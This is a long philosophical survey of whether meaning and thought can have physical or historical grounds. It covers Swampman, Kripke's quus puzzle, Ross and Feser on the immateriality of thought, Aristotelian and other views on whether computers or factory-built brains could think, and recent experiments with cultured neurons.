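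Neander answered the objection in "Swampcow" (1996) by comparing meaning with water. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but consists of XYZ instead of H₂O. People who knew no chemistry would have been wrong to call it water, because a liquid's hidden nature, not their first impression, determines whether it is water. Likewise, an accidental copy of a cow would not be a cow, since biologists define species by descent. If thought also has a hidden nature, and that nature is historical, Swampman only appears to think. Neander therefore wants philosophers to judge teleosemantics by how well it explains the thoughts of actual people and animals, and then to accept what it implies about Swampman.

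She also explains why the appearance is so convincing. In the real world, anything as intricately organised as an eye has a history of selection or design, so people are used to inferring a function from the organisation. This inference is reliable except in cases like the swamp. Dretske adds the example of a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a car identical to his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of petrol. He says the gauge is not failing to do anything, because nobody designed it to show anything, even though people may be tempted to call it broken.

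Neander's comparison is legitimate, but its force depends on how well supported the theory already is. Chemists had strong independent reasons to identify water with H₂O before anyone worried about XYZ. Teleosemantics has no comparable success while its defenders disagree about what a frog's state means. The Tercel example also shows less than Dretske wants, because it is much easier to deny that a gauge has a function than to deny that an apparently frightened man is afraid of anything.

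The problem arises in realistic cases as well as impossible coincidences. Sober discussed the first Stegosaurus born with cooling fins on its back because of a mutation. He was inclined to say that the fins were not an adaptation in that animal, although they were an adaptation in its descendants. If a mutation produced a new kind of perceptual state, the same reasoning would make the state meaningless in the first animal and meaningful in its descendants, even if it guided all of them to food in the same way.

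An Aristotelian who wants to derive the brain's purpose from evolution faces the same difficulty, because Swampman's body matches Davidson's in every part. If a difference in ancestry is enough to leave Swampman's brain without a purpose, then examining Davidson's brain could not reveal what gives it one.

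## Whether any physical state has a definite meaning: the Aristotelian revival, 1982 to 2026

Millikan and Neander disagreed about what a frog's state means, but both thought its meaning could come from physical facts about frogs and their ancestors. Some present-day Aristotelians argue that physical facts, past or present, can never give a state a meaning as exact as that of a human thought. Their main example comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke.

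### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has never calculated with a number as high as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a function Kripke calls quus, rather than addition. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5.

So 52 quus 3 is 55, the same as 52 plus 3. But neither 68 nor 57 is less than 57, so 68 quus 57 is 5. If she has meant quus all along, then 125 is wrong by her own standard. Her earlier sums don't count against this suggestion, because plus and quus give the same answers for all of them.

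She might reply that she remembers thinking "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic will ask what she meant by "plus" when she thought that. If she states a rule that defines addition for all numbers, he can ask what she meant by the words in the rule. Most adults have added numbers above 57, but everyone has only added numbers up to some size, so the sceptic can define quus with a larger number instead. He concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

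Kripke extended the puzzle to machines, partly in unpublished lectures. Feser explains the machine version in a 2012 blog post, relying on the philosopher Jeff Buechner's account of those lectures. Suppose a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57, and someone now enters 68 + 57. The table shows how each possible output looks under each reading of the machine.

| Output | If the machine is supposed to add | If it is supposed to compute quus |
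|---|---|---|
| 125 | Correct | Malfunction |
| 5 | Malfunction | Correct |

Calling the 5 a malfunction assumes that the machine's job is to add. Feser makes the same point about a stuck gear. Relative to an unusual enough program, the gear is supposed to stick, and the machine malfunctions if the gear turns freely.

### Ross's argument

Kripke's sceptic doubts that people mean plus and that machines compute it. The American philosopher James Ross thought that only the doubt about machines was justified. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used it to argue that thinking cannot be wholly physical:

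1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding numbers and drawing logical inferences. It is determinate, in a sense unrelated to determinism, if it in fact carries out one particular function and no function incompatible with it.

Ross supports the first premise with an example from logic. Someone who reasons "if it is raining, the streets are wet; it is raining; so the streets are wet" is using modus ponens, a form of argument that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Unless there is a fact about whether she is using this form or one that sometimes fails, there is no fact about whether she has reasoned validly. Similarly, someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, provided she made no mistake.

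To support his second premise, Ross generalises quus. One of his functions differs from addition only after 10⁴⁰ years, so no machine will last long enough to reveal the difference. He compares the problem to fitting a curve to a finite set of points, since many curves will fit. Even an endless record of what a machine does would not settle which function it computes, because the record would leave out what the machine might have done instead. Ross concludes that "the machine adds the way puppets walk." People say it adds because it reliably gives the results that they get by adding, and those results are useful even if the machine is not really adding.

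Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, replies to a critic who might say that people only simulate adding too. If nobody ever really reasons by a valid form, he argues, then no argument is valid, including the critic's. Mathematics, on which the sciences rely, would also lose its standing. To deny that people add, the critic must know what adding would be, and knowing that is itself an exact thought of the kind she denies.

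This works against the claim that thoughts have no definite content at all. It works less well against a moderate critic who says that thoughts are definite enough to exclude quus, but not every function that differs from addition only in cases no calculation could reach. She can still understand "addition" well enough to argue about it. Ross would say that an inference is either valid or not, but she can answer that validity belongs to the form of an argument, and that people's thinking may follow the form closely without matching it in every conceivable case.

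Peter Dillard, Ross's most persistent critic, likewise says that whether one sentence of a formal language follows from others has nothing to do with facts about human thinking. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, agrees that facts about what follows from what may exist independently of people. But he asks how anyone's thinking could conform to a valid form if nothing gave it that form rather than an invalid one.

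Dillard also suggests, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that people count as adding or reasoning as long as what they say does not strike others as bizarre. Feser answers that beginners find some valid arguments bizarre, such as "either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; so the sky is blue", while many will nod at invalid ones, such as "if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining". He adds that if words need something to fix their meaning, nods and puzzled looks need it too.

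### Wiring, designers and ancestors

Several readers of Feser's 2012 post thought that one could find out what a calculator computes by opening it. A machine built for quus needs something that checks whether a number has reached 57, and an ordinary adding circuit has no such part. An engineer who knew the circuit could predict the answer 125 without waiting for it. One reader, a former programmer, said that explorers who found a calculator on an alien planet could work out which kind it was.

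Feser holds that the engineer can learn from this what the machine will do, but not what it is supposed to do. A quus machine that had lost the part that checks for 57 might have the same wiring as an intact adding machine. Saying that the machine would give 125 if it were working properly assumes that its proper work is adding. Feser answers Dillard's appeal to logic gates in the same way, arguing that whether a circuit is an AND gate or a faulty gate of another kind depends on its designer.

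The limits of real machines make this less fanciful. Another reader described a pocket calculator that shows "Error" when a number gets too large. The calculator may be adding until it reaches its limit and then indicating that it has reached it, computing a function that has "Error" as one of its values, or failing to add. A computer scientist remarked in the same discussion that every practical machine eventually runs out of digits, so strictly speaking they all compute something like quus.

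The wiring does, however, show whether plus or Kripke's original quus describes what the machine is disposed to do, which the record of past answers could not show. It still leaves open which answers would be correct. A critic can therefore accept that the machine has no standard of correctness of its own and still say that it adds, in the sense that its circuit is organised to produce sums.

That answer is less satisfactory for people. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, but she still means addition by "plus", which is why her answers are mistakes. Kripke used this kind of case against the view that dispositions alone determine what a person means.

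Feser accepts that the designer's intentions can settle the calculator's function, but the function then comes from someone else's thought, as step 2 of the final-cause argument says. He also does not want to explain human thought by making God the brain's programmer. A person's thoughts would then be no more her own than a sentence's meaning belongs to its ink, and God would be doing everyone's thinking.

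In Feser's view, evolution does not settle the matter either, because any program that natural selection might have favoured has an alternative with the same survival value. Ancestors who added would have left no more descendants than ancestors whose version of quus differed from addition only for numbers they never needed. A follower of Millikan can reply that this difference helped nobody survive and so does not help explain why the mechanism exists, but the same is true of the correct sums for those numbers.

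The philosopher Brian Leftow suggests adding a person's surroundings to the facts about her brain. Feser replies that the brain and its surroundings can be treated as one large machine, and the question of malfunction then arises again for that machine. He also borrows an example from John Haldane. Any closed figure with straight sides that has three angles also has three sides, and vice versa, so whatever causes someone to think of one property is also an instance of the other. Yet having three angles and having three sides are different concepts, and it takes some geometry to show that they always go together.

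### Knowledge and fact

Dillard also charges Ross with confusing what people can know with what is the case. Physical evidence may not reveal which function a system carries out, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about which one it is. Feser answers that the puzzle is about what the facts are, not what the evidence shows. Kripke says that even an omniscient God would find no fact establishing that a speaker meant plus rather than quus. Feser compares this to a geometry teacher's statement that no perfect circle exists in the material world, which is a claim about what material things are like rather than a report that nobody has found one.

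In 2014 Dillard offered a parallel from biology. In mitosis, a cell's nucleus divides into two nuclei with the same chromosomes as the original. Dillard's invented process, "schmitosis", matches mitosis for the first 10ⁿ divisions and then yields entirely different chromosomes. If *n* is large enough, all the cell divisions that have ever happened fit both descriptions. Yet there is a fact about whether a cell undergoes mitosis, and mitosis is a physical process.

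Feser accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that the cases are parallel, because a dividing cell has no semantic content. His reply narrows Ross's second premise, which was that *no* physical process is determinate. Ross held that a falling body satisfies some rival law as well as it satisfies the law of falling bodies. If a cell definitely undergoes mitosis even though its record also fits schmitosis, then fitting two descriptions is not enough to make a process indeterminate. Feser therefore needs a further reason why content in particular cannot be physical.

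In his paper, Ross allows that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings and carbon crystals, because a description of them includes the kind of matter they consist of. He suggests that addition is different, because a machine with gears and an electronic machine both supposedly add, and no description of either material could single out addition. A functionalist can answer that the same pattern of causes may also occur in gears and in silicon, which brings the dispute back to Chalmers's conditions for implementing a program.

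### From the brain to the whole animal

If Ross is right, the contrast between a watch and a brain has to change, because a brain state considered only as physics has no more definite conceptual content than a computer state. Feser imagines that whenever someone thinks about circles, the activity in her brain traces out a literal circle. Physically, this would be one loop of a particular size, and not quite round. Nothing about it would make it stand for circles in general instead of ovals or thousand-sided figures. The same is true of a circle on a screen. A defender who follows Feser therefore cannot exempt the brain by saying that neurons differ from transistors.

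Feser (2017) places the relevant difference in the nature of the whole rational animal. He holds that a human being is a single substance with both bodily and incorporeal operations, and that the incorporeal ones normally need sensation and imagination. He suggests that when someone thinks that snow is white, the neural activity might be the material cause of a single event and the activity of the rational soul its formal cause. He compares this with the way sentences express propositions. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so the proposition is not identical with either string of sounds, but people need some such string to convey it. He is therefore not surprised that brain damage can impair thought, just as damage to a sentence can make it unreadable. Ross held a similar view, and a later version of *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* ends with a section on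 the "indispensability of animality to human personality".

Feser also distinguishes being directed at something from having concepts, which the final-cause argument treats together as intrinsic meaning. He says a dog's desire for food is directed at the food and is entirely material, because Aristotelian matter already contains ends. In this broad sense, even a match is directed at producing flame. But he denies that the dog has the concept of meat. Following Hilary Putnam, he points out that a dog would be just as satisfied with vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted like meat, so no fact settles whether its state represents meat or the substitute. On this view, only concepts require something immaterial, so an Aristotelian has two reasons to deny meaning to a computer. It lacks even the dog's kind of directedness because it is an artifact with only imposed ends, and it lacks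 concepts because it is purely physical.

The second reason does not involve final causes and would apply to any purely physical thing, whether grown or manufactured. But Ross's argument does not show that a computer *is* purely physical. He takes this as beyond doubt, as most people would. If no behaviour or wiring could establish that a person is adding, though, a computer's behaviour and wiring cannot establish that it has no immaterial side. When Dillard raised the problem of knowing other people's thoughts, Feser answered that every theory of mind faces it. To explain why humans have an intellect and computers do not, Feser has to rely on his account of their natures, in which a human has a substantial form and a computer only an accidental one.

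### From computation back to Aristotle

Feser's other argument about computers starts from the possibility that nature really does compute. In "From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again" (2016), he agrees that Searle's critics have failed to refute his claim that computation depends on an observer. But he thinks that Searle also needed to show that there is no good positive case for computation in nature, and Feser believes there is one. In outline, the argument runs:

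1. Modern thinkers generally assume that nature contains no substantial forms or intrinsic ends.
2. If they are right, then nothing in nature computes except relative to an observer, as Searle says.
3. But physics, biology and neuroscience give good reasons to believe that some natural things do compute.
4. So the modern assumption is false.

Feser (2017) concludes in *Science, computers, and Aristotle* that anyone who thinks the brain, the genome or the universe is a kind of computer is an Aristotelian, knowingly or not.

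The quus puzzle helps explain why computation might need forms and purposes. A program resembles a formal cause because it is an arrangement that different materials can share. A system runs one program and not another only if some of its possible outputs would be malfunctions, and that seems to require the system to have a purpose. In 2012 Feser discussed what Buechner calls a "telos in Nature", a purpose in the natural world itself. Such a purpose would determine which program a brain runs without appeal to a programmer, but a materialist who accepted it would give up the materialist conception of matter.

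Searle can accept premise 2 and reject premise 3, since he denies that even brains intrinsically compute. Others will reject premise 2 based on Chalmers's account of implementation or Piccinini's, which has a standard for malfunction but no substantial forms. To defend premise 2, Feser has to show that these accounts fail or that they implicitly rely on Aristotelian ends.

The 2016 argument is also hard to combine with Ross's. If a natural end can settle that a brain is adding and not computing quus, then a material process can be determinate, which Ross denies. In his 2013 paper, Feser says that something can be directed at a range of things and not exactly one, as a vague word is directed at a range of meanings. But a natural end that vague might not rule out every version of quus. The two arguments are compatible if natural ends settle a program only roughly and an exact grasp of the function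 requires an intellect. The brain could then be a natural computer without its computing amounting to conceptual thought.

### Feser and Madden on artificial intelligence

Feser applies the distinction between concepts and images to AI in *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, his First Things review of *How to Create a Mind* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil explains the mind as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, which engineers could copy in a computer. Recognisers for lines and loops trigger recognisers for letters, which together trigger one that recognises the word PEAR. Feser asks whether this recogniser stands for pears, for the word, or for shapes that merely look like the word. He thinks connecting it to more recognisers does not help, because the same question arises about the larger system.

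He adds that such a machine would not have even an animal's mind, just as a program that models root growth and photosynthesis is not a plant. This comparison assumes part of what is at issue. A simulated plant produces no sugar, but a machine that works out a proof may have produced an actual proof.

In *The illusion of AI*, Feser (2024) announced an essay, "The Illusion of Artificial Intelligence", in a journal of the Word on Fire Institute. Its title suggests that chatbots had not changed his mind. A reader of the announcement raised a difficulty from within Feser's own tradition. Medieval philosophers held that what a thing does reflects what it is, and recent AI systems answer questions, write stories and translate languages, so they would seem to be rational.

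An Aristotelian can reply that the principle concerns what a thing really does, which its products may not reveal. Ross describes a device that goes to an address, takes out an envelope containing the answer in code, and hands it over unopened. The device could give every answer an adding machine gives, but it would not be adding. The example is convincing about that device, but it proves less about a machine that works out its answers step by step, because such a machine gets its answers in a different way.

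The philosopher James Madden, who has written a Thomistic book on the mind, reaches a more guarded conclusion with a different argument. In *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why*, a lecture for the University of Dallas, he distinguishes intelligence, consciousness and rationality. Intelligence is the power to solve problems, learn and acquire skills, and he thinks some machines clearly have it. Consciousness means having experiences, such as the sting of snow on a bare hand. Rationality is the ability to act and believe for reasons one understands, and he holds that it requires consciousness.

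Madden argues from what we should expect of a thing whose parts were all chosen for a function. A stapler on a desk is probably shiny, because metal tends to be. We have no such reason to expect it to be yellow, so without looking we should bet that it isn't. Madden says that a computer's function, turning inputs into outputs, does not require experience, and that nothing known about silicon or copper gives us reason to expect it. He concludes that computers are probably not conscious, and therefore probably not rational.

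Madden does not accept conversation as a test for consciousness. He expects that neuroscience will completely explain why someone who tastes chocolate smiles and says "mmmm", and that the explanation will not mention what the chocolate tastes like to her. If so, the same behaviour in a machine is no evidence of experience. This is awkward for his lecture, because a complete explanation of why Madden says he is conscious would not mention his consciousness either.

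Madden admits that sodium and potassium moving across membranes give no more reason to expect consciousness than copper does, and that even human consciousness is therefore improbable on its face. But people know from their own case that they are conscious, so unpromising parts do not rule consciousness out. Madden therefore does not claim that a conscious machine is impossible. He offers to bet against one, though he doubts that anybody could ever settle the bet.

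Madden uses neither quus nor final causes, and his conclusion is too weak for the final-cause argument, which needs to show that no computer could think. He also counts problem-solving machines as intelligent whether or not they are conscious. By his definitions, a machine could be more intelligent than every human and still not be rational.

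## Whether a brain built in a factory would have a final cause

Feser traces the meaning of a person's thoughts to what a human being is, and Millikan traces it to a history of copying. Ordinarily we don't have to choose between these accounts, because every human being has human ancestors. But we would have to choose if a factory built a brain that matched a living woman's atom by atom, because it would have the same structure as hers without the same history. This brain poses a dilemma for a defender of the final-cause argument. If it has an intrinsic end, then a manufactured thing can have one, and if it doesn't, two physically identical brains differ in whether they think.

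If what a body does depends on its physical state, and the factory brain were placed in a copy of the woman's body, nothing either woman did should reveal such a difference. Someone who believes that an immaterial intellect guides the body could expect the duplicate to stare blankly or babble. That would reveal the difference, but the defender could not say which answer was right until the experiment was done.

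Thinking seems unlikely to depend only on where a brain came from, though it isn't contradictory to say that only one of the two women thinks, even if they behave alike. A perfect forgery of a banknote, after all, differs from a real one only in its origin. Suppose the duplicate finds the factory's invoice for her own brain. If a factory brain cannot think, she ought to conclude that she has never had a thought, but she would have to think to conclude that. The defender can reply that she concludes nothing and only produces the words. Yet the original woman would produce the same words if someone planted the invoice for her to find. She may still know that she thinks, but anyone else would have to check the factory's records to find out which of the two women knew it.

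### Searle on artificial brains

Near the end of his 1980 paper, Searle asks whether a man-made machine could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like a human one, with axons, dendrites and the rest. He answers that it obviously could: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." His answer does not depend on the manufacturers' purposes.

Searle also leaves open whether a mind needs neurons. He says Martians might have thoughts even if their brains were made of different stuff, and that whether they could is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. In 1990 he wrote that, for all anyone knew, people might be able to build a thinking machine from silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Cuda (1985) describes his position more strictly, as requiring a conscious organism to be made of the proper material, most obviously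 neurons. The descriptions are compatible if the proper material is whatever has the relevant causal powers.

Neurons burn glucose, take up dyes and have weight, as well as making other neurons fire. Anyone who builds a brain from another material has to leave out some of these powers, and Searle cannot say which omissions matter until somebody knows how neurons produce thought. An exact duplicate avoids this difficulty because it omits nothing. Searle's concession that such a duplicate could think therefore does not commit him to any view about a machine that differs from a brain in any way.

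An Aristotelian can't use Searle's answer to the dilemma either, because Searle denies that meaning requires an intrinsic end. He holds that all functions depend on what people value, so he thinks that neither the woman's brain nor the factory-built one has an intrinsic end.

### Replicants

Feser (2015), in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, discusses a fictional case close to the factory brain. The film's replicants are artificial people whom the Tyrell Corporation makes as slave labour. The philosopher Ross Barham had suggested that Aristotle's four causes are easier to identify in replicants than in human beings, because the corporation's plans supply the replicants' final cause. Feser thinks this is backwards. He says we discover a natural thing's ends by observing how it tends to act when it is mature and healthy. For example, we can know that copper tends to conduct electricity without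 knowing whether God made it.

Feser considers two readings of the film. If replicants are like robots, they have only accidental forms, and they are not literally rational, just as a statue of a man does not literally have eyes. But replicants consist at least partly of biological material, and an X-ray apparently would not expose one. This suggests an organic unity, which would mean that they have substantial forms. Feser separates the question of what they are from the question of where they came from, so on this second reading they would be rational animals, and therefore human beings with very unusual origins, more like clones than androids.

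On this reading, a manufactured thing can have an intrinsic end, and Tyrell's plan for it is a second end that he imposes. Likewise, a person born into slavery has her own purposes, which her owner's do not replace.

It is harder to say how anyone could tell which reading was correct. In the film, the detective Rick Deckard gives a woman named Rachael a long psychological test to find out whether she is a replicant. Feser thinks a mere mechanism could behave as if it were rational, so such a test cannot settle his question. Biological material does not settle it either, since Tarzan's hammock is an artifact made entirely of living vines. The most promising evidence is how the parts depend on the whole. A human body heals its cuts and replaces its blood, and its organs keep one another alive.

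By that evidence, the factory's duplicate is as much a natural whole as the original woman, because the duplicate's cuts also heal and her marrow also makes blood. An Aristotelian who wants to treat the two differently would have to add origin to the test, but Feser says that origin does not determine what a thing is. Feser should therefore say that the complete duplicate is a human being with an intrinsic end.

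His method is less helpful for a machine that resembles a living thing only in some respects. When discussing quus, he held that a machine's wiring and behaviour do not settle what it is supposed to do, but here he says that observing how a thing behaves is enough to discover its ends. The two claims are consistent if observation reveals the ends only of things that have natures of their own. But the observer is trying to find out whether a replicant has such a nature.

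A follower of Aquinas may also ask where the duplicate's intellect would come from. Aquinas held that God creates each human soul directly, while the parents only prepare the matter for it. The factory would then prepare the matter, as parents do. Nobody could confirm from outside that God had supplied the soul, but the same is true of a newborn baby, and Feser has no doubt that a clone would be human.

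### A hammer and its maker's brain

The other answer is that the factory brain has only its manufacturers' purposes, which would make the brain resemble a tool. The novelist John C. Wright and a critic, Dr Andreassen, debated where a tool's purpose lies. Andreassen objected to Wright's example of two physically identical hammers, one manufactured and one formed by chance. He agreed that nothing in the hammers themselves distinguished them, but said that one could still distinguish them physically by examining "a different set of atoms", those in the designer's brain.

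Wright, in *Debating with the Tin Woodman of Oz*, replies with a thought experiment. Someone finds the atoms in the hammersmith's brain that supposedly make the hammer a tool, then repeatedly rearranges them and quickly puts them back. The hammer would alternate between being a tool and a purposeless object, although nothing in it changes. Wright infers that a final cause is not an empirical property.

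The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the purpose is not a physical property of the hammer alone, which Andreassen had already granted. A woman can become a widow when her husband dies on another continent, though her own body has not changed, and nobody concludes that widowhood lies outside the physical world. Andreassen could also say that the purpose depends on what the smith had in mind while making the hammer, which no later surgery can change.

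The experiment works better against the idea that a brain gets its end from its maker. Suppose the factory brain's end depended on what the plant manager currently wanted from it. Then surgeons could switch the duplicate's thoughts off and on by rearranging the manager's brain, even while she was mid-sentence in another city. If her end depended instead on what the manager wanted when signing the order, then whether she was thirsty today would depend on a decision made before she existed. A defender who denies that she has an intrinsic end would do better to say that she has no thoughts at all, whatever the manager intended.

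Another of Wright's examples gives this denial less support than it might seem to. In *Final Cause, or, Hammers and Letters in a Lifeless Universe*, he imagines ink that splashes by chance into an exact copy of a handyman's letter, down to a misspelling of "nuncupatory". He says the copy means nothing, because nobody wrote it and that universe contains nobody to read it. But a letter needs a reader, whereas the factory's duplicate would respond to a letter as the original woman does. To conclude that her states are also only marks, one would have to assume that she isn't really reading.

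Wright does not rule out an artificial mind. In *The Cabinet of Wisdom X Final Questions about Finality*, he argues that nobody could design a mind, but he counts something as designed only if the designer's will determines what it thinks. If somebody gathered scrap metal and somehow gave it self-awareness and moral independence, he says, it would be a living thing "in every real sense of the term". Its maker could choose its appetites and educate it, as parents do with a child, but could not choose its conclusions. Likewise, the factory's engineers could specify every atom of a brain without deciding what its owner will believe in ten years.

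### Koons on barrels of DNA

In *Design and Teleology*, Koons, an Aristotelian philosopher at the University of Texas, imagines a billionaire who builds a chemical plant that fills barrels with copies of his genome and launches them into space. The plant copies something human, but nobody is tempted to say that it has made a human being, and the billionaire has not had trillions of children. Koons concludes that a DNA molecule counts as a copy of a gene only when it functions as a gene in a living organism of the right kind.

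He uses the example against theories like Millikan's. He argues that reproduction cannot explain what anything is for if we have to know what genes are for before we can say what counts as reproduction. Millikan can reply that she defines copying without mentioning life or purpose. Roughly, one thing copies another if they share a feature because of a causal process, and a different feature in the original would have led to a matching difference in the copy. By this definition, the barrels contain copies of the billionaire's DNA, although they do not contain his children. The example does show that exact copies of a living thing's parts need not add up to a living thing, but the factory brain, unlike the DNA in the barrels, is in a working body.

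Koons's own account is that a thing is supposed to produce a certain result in certain circumstances if and only if its nature includes the power to do so. This account does not refer to the thing's history. He also says that a designer can give a thing an end that is still its own. If the factory's duplicate shares the woman's nature, she also shares the woman's ends.

It is less clear whether the duplicate would share the woman's nature, because Koons doubts that facts about particles settle all the facts about organisms. He argues that quantum mechanics has removed any compelling reason to believe that they do. If he is right, a factory might put every particle in place and still fail to produce a human being. But he also thinks biological forms give organisms real powers, such as growth and sensation, so a body without a human form should be unable to do something that human bodies do.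 On his view, if the duplicate grew, talked and learned as the woman does, that would be evidence that the factory had made a human being.

Koons especially criticizes the idea that whether a person thinks now depends on her distant past. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Alexander Pruss, set on a duplicate of Earth where extraterrestrials take every organism at the moment of death to its own universe, where it has the greatest possible number of descendants. Koons says that natural selection cannot operate because every organism reproduces equally well, so on Millikan's theory nobody on the duplicate Earth has ever had a thought, even though events there are exactly the same as on ours.

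This objection is weaker than it looks. Hearts are common on the duplicate Earth because earlier hearts pumped and their owners left more descendants there, before the extraterrestrials arrived for them. A follower of Millikan can choose to count only those descendants. But this doesn't answer the more general complaint that a theory of this kind lets two people with the same present constitution differ in whether they think.

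### One brain with four histories

The main theories are easiest to compare if the brain stays the same and only its history varies. Suppose that a woman is thirsty and remembers her sister's wedding. Her brain could have reached its present state in any of four ways:

- It grew in her mother's womb and developed as she lived her life.
- A factory scanned another woman's brain and built a copy.
- Engineers who had never examined a brain designed an organ for thinking, and by an extraordinary coincidence their design matched hers, including the apparent memory of a wedding.
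- Lightning assembled it in a swamp, as in Davidson's story.

In each case it is in a matching body. The table gives each theory's answer to whether the woman with this brain thinks.

| Theory | Born | Copied from a scan | Designed from scratch | Assembled by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian, as Feser applies it | Yes | Yes, if she is a single living whole | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
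| Teleosemantic, following Millikan | Yes | Probably, if the scan counts as copying | Perhaps, with functions that come from the engineers' intentions | No |
| Searlean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functionalist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dennettian | Yes, with no deeper fact about what she means | The same | The same | The same, but her past is no help in interpreting her |

No theory in the table implies that only the woman who was born thinks. An Aristotelian could claim this by making natural origin essential, but that conflicts with Aristotle's practice of looking for the source of change inside the thing. Of the theories in the table, only Millikan's makes whether the woman thinks depend on her history, and it rules out the accident more firmly than it rules out either product of the factory.

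The functionalist's row may be less secure than it looks. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, which makes the four histories irrelevant. But Koons argues that they also need a standard of normal working, because a patient with locked-in syndrome has a mind although almost none of her thoughts lead to movement. He also imagines a manipulator who would alter a person's brain if she departed from a script, but never has to. She is obviously still thinking, even though it is no longer true that she would have acted differently if she had thought differently. A functionalist can say that her states *normally* have certain effects, but Koons thinks that only natures or evolutionary history can explain "normally". If a functionalist uses evolutionary history to explain it, the four histories matter again.

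History can also affect what a thought is about without affecting whether there is a thought. The scanned copy's memory of the wedding traces back to a real wedding, although she wasn't there. The designed woman seems to remember a sister who never existed, so many philosophers would say that her memory is about nobody. Thirst does not depend in the same way on having met a particular person.

### Whether a scan counts as copying

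The word "probably" in Millikan's row depends on whether the factory-built brain meets her three conditions for having a proper function. It meets the first two. It is clearly a copy in her sense, because if a connection between two neurons had been stronger in the original, the scanner would have recorded this and the factory would have made the corresponding connection stronger. Earlier brains also performed the relevant function, since they guided their owners by representing the world.

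The remaining condition is that this work must help to explain why the copy exists. It does if the factory sells thinking brains and chose this woman because hers works well. But suppose the factory makes anatomical models, doesn't care whether they think, and scanned her brain only because it was the first available. Her brain still has its structure because similar brains helped her ancestors to survive, and the copy has that structure because hers does.

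That chain may seem too weak. A plaster cast of a heart also owes its shape to the success of earlier hearts, but nobody calls it a malfunctioning heart. A follower of Millikan can answer that the cast leaves out the muscle and valves that let hearts pump, whereas the scan copies everything that let the original brain do its work. On that reading, a full copy meets the conditions even if its makers wanted only a model.

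The designed brain is a harder case. Millikan allows a maker's intention to give a new artifact a function, so if the engineers wanted an organ that represents the world, the brain may have that function from the start. But in the terms of the final-cause argument, this would be an imposed end. Suppose the factory then builds a second brain because the first worked well. The second has a function because it was copied from an item that succeeded, while the first had only what the engineers gave it, even though no examination could tell the two apart.

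The first Stegosaurus with cooling fins posed a similar problem, which Koons extends to consciousness. He argues that on a theory like Millikan's, the first animal with the neural structures for consciousness was not conscious, but its children were. Since the first animal and its children behaved in much the same way, he concludes that consciousness was of no use to the children. The inference is fair if the theory is meant to cover consciousness. A defender who applies the theory only to meaning can answer that calling a state meaningful places it in a history that explains why it is there, without adding any new force to it.

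### A brain without a body

So far the factory has supplied a body as well as a brain, which matters to an Aristotelian. Aristotle says that a hand cut off from its body is a hand only in name, because it can no longer do a hand's work. A brain is also an organ, and the end it serves belongs to the whole animal. If the factory made only the brain and kept it alive in a tank, the brain might be a living part that belongs to no whole.

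But surgeons might one day rescue a woman's brain from her dying body and keep it alive in a tank. Few people would be confident that she had stopped thinking, particularly if she later got a new body and described her time in the tank. An Aristotelian can call her a severely damaged human being. Feser says that a dog that has lost a leg is still by nature four-legged, and that a person with brain damage is still by nature rational. He applies the same reasoning to dogs with genetic defects, so it covers creatures that never had the missing part. A factory brain that had never had a body might then count as a human being missing nearly everything except a brain.

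The alternative is that the factory brain is only tissue until technicians connect it to a body. It then acquires an intrinsic end, although its own structure has hardly changed. This is consistent, since a graft also becomes part of a tree when it takes. But it makes thought depend on a connection that technicians could perhaps imitate by giving the brain the right signals and hormones. If the imitation were good enough, the brain could go through the same changes as one in a body.

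Only the Aristotelian has to decide whether a brain in a tank is a human being before deciding whether it thinks. Searle traces some thirst to chemical changes in the hypothalamus, so he has no reason to deny that the brain could be thirsty if those changes occurred. For Millikan, guiding a body is still part of what the brain is for, even if it has no body to guide. A functionalist would look at the brain's pattern of activity and its inputs and outputs.

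### Neurons in a dish

Laboratories already grow living human neurons that have never been part of a person's brain. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, and several universities reported that cultured neurons had learned to play a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Some of the neurons came from mice, and the researchers grew others from human stem cells. About 800,000 cells lay on a chip whose electrodes stimulated them and recorded their activity.

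The researchers encoded the ball's position by stimulating different electrodes, and they used the firing in chosen parts of the culture to move the paddle. The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation after a hit and several seconds of irregular stimulation after a miss. The cultures' rallies became longer within five minutes of play, but those of cultures without this feedback did not.

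The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". The researchers meant that the neurons responded to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes. The following year, a group of neuroscientists objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, that the experiment did not justify claims of sentience or intelligence. The objection is reasonable, because most readers take sentience to mean having feelings, and longer rallies are not evidence of feelings.

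In 2023 a team led by Indiana University researchers connected a brain organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to a computer system that identified speakers from recordings of vowels. The system improved with training, but not when a drug prevented the tissue from changing its connections. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a machine that contains living human neurons.

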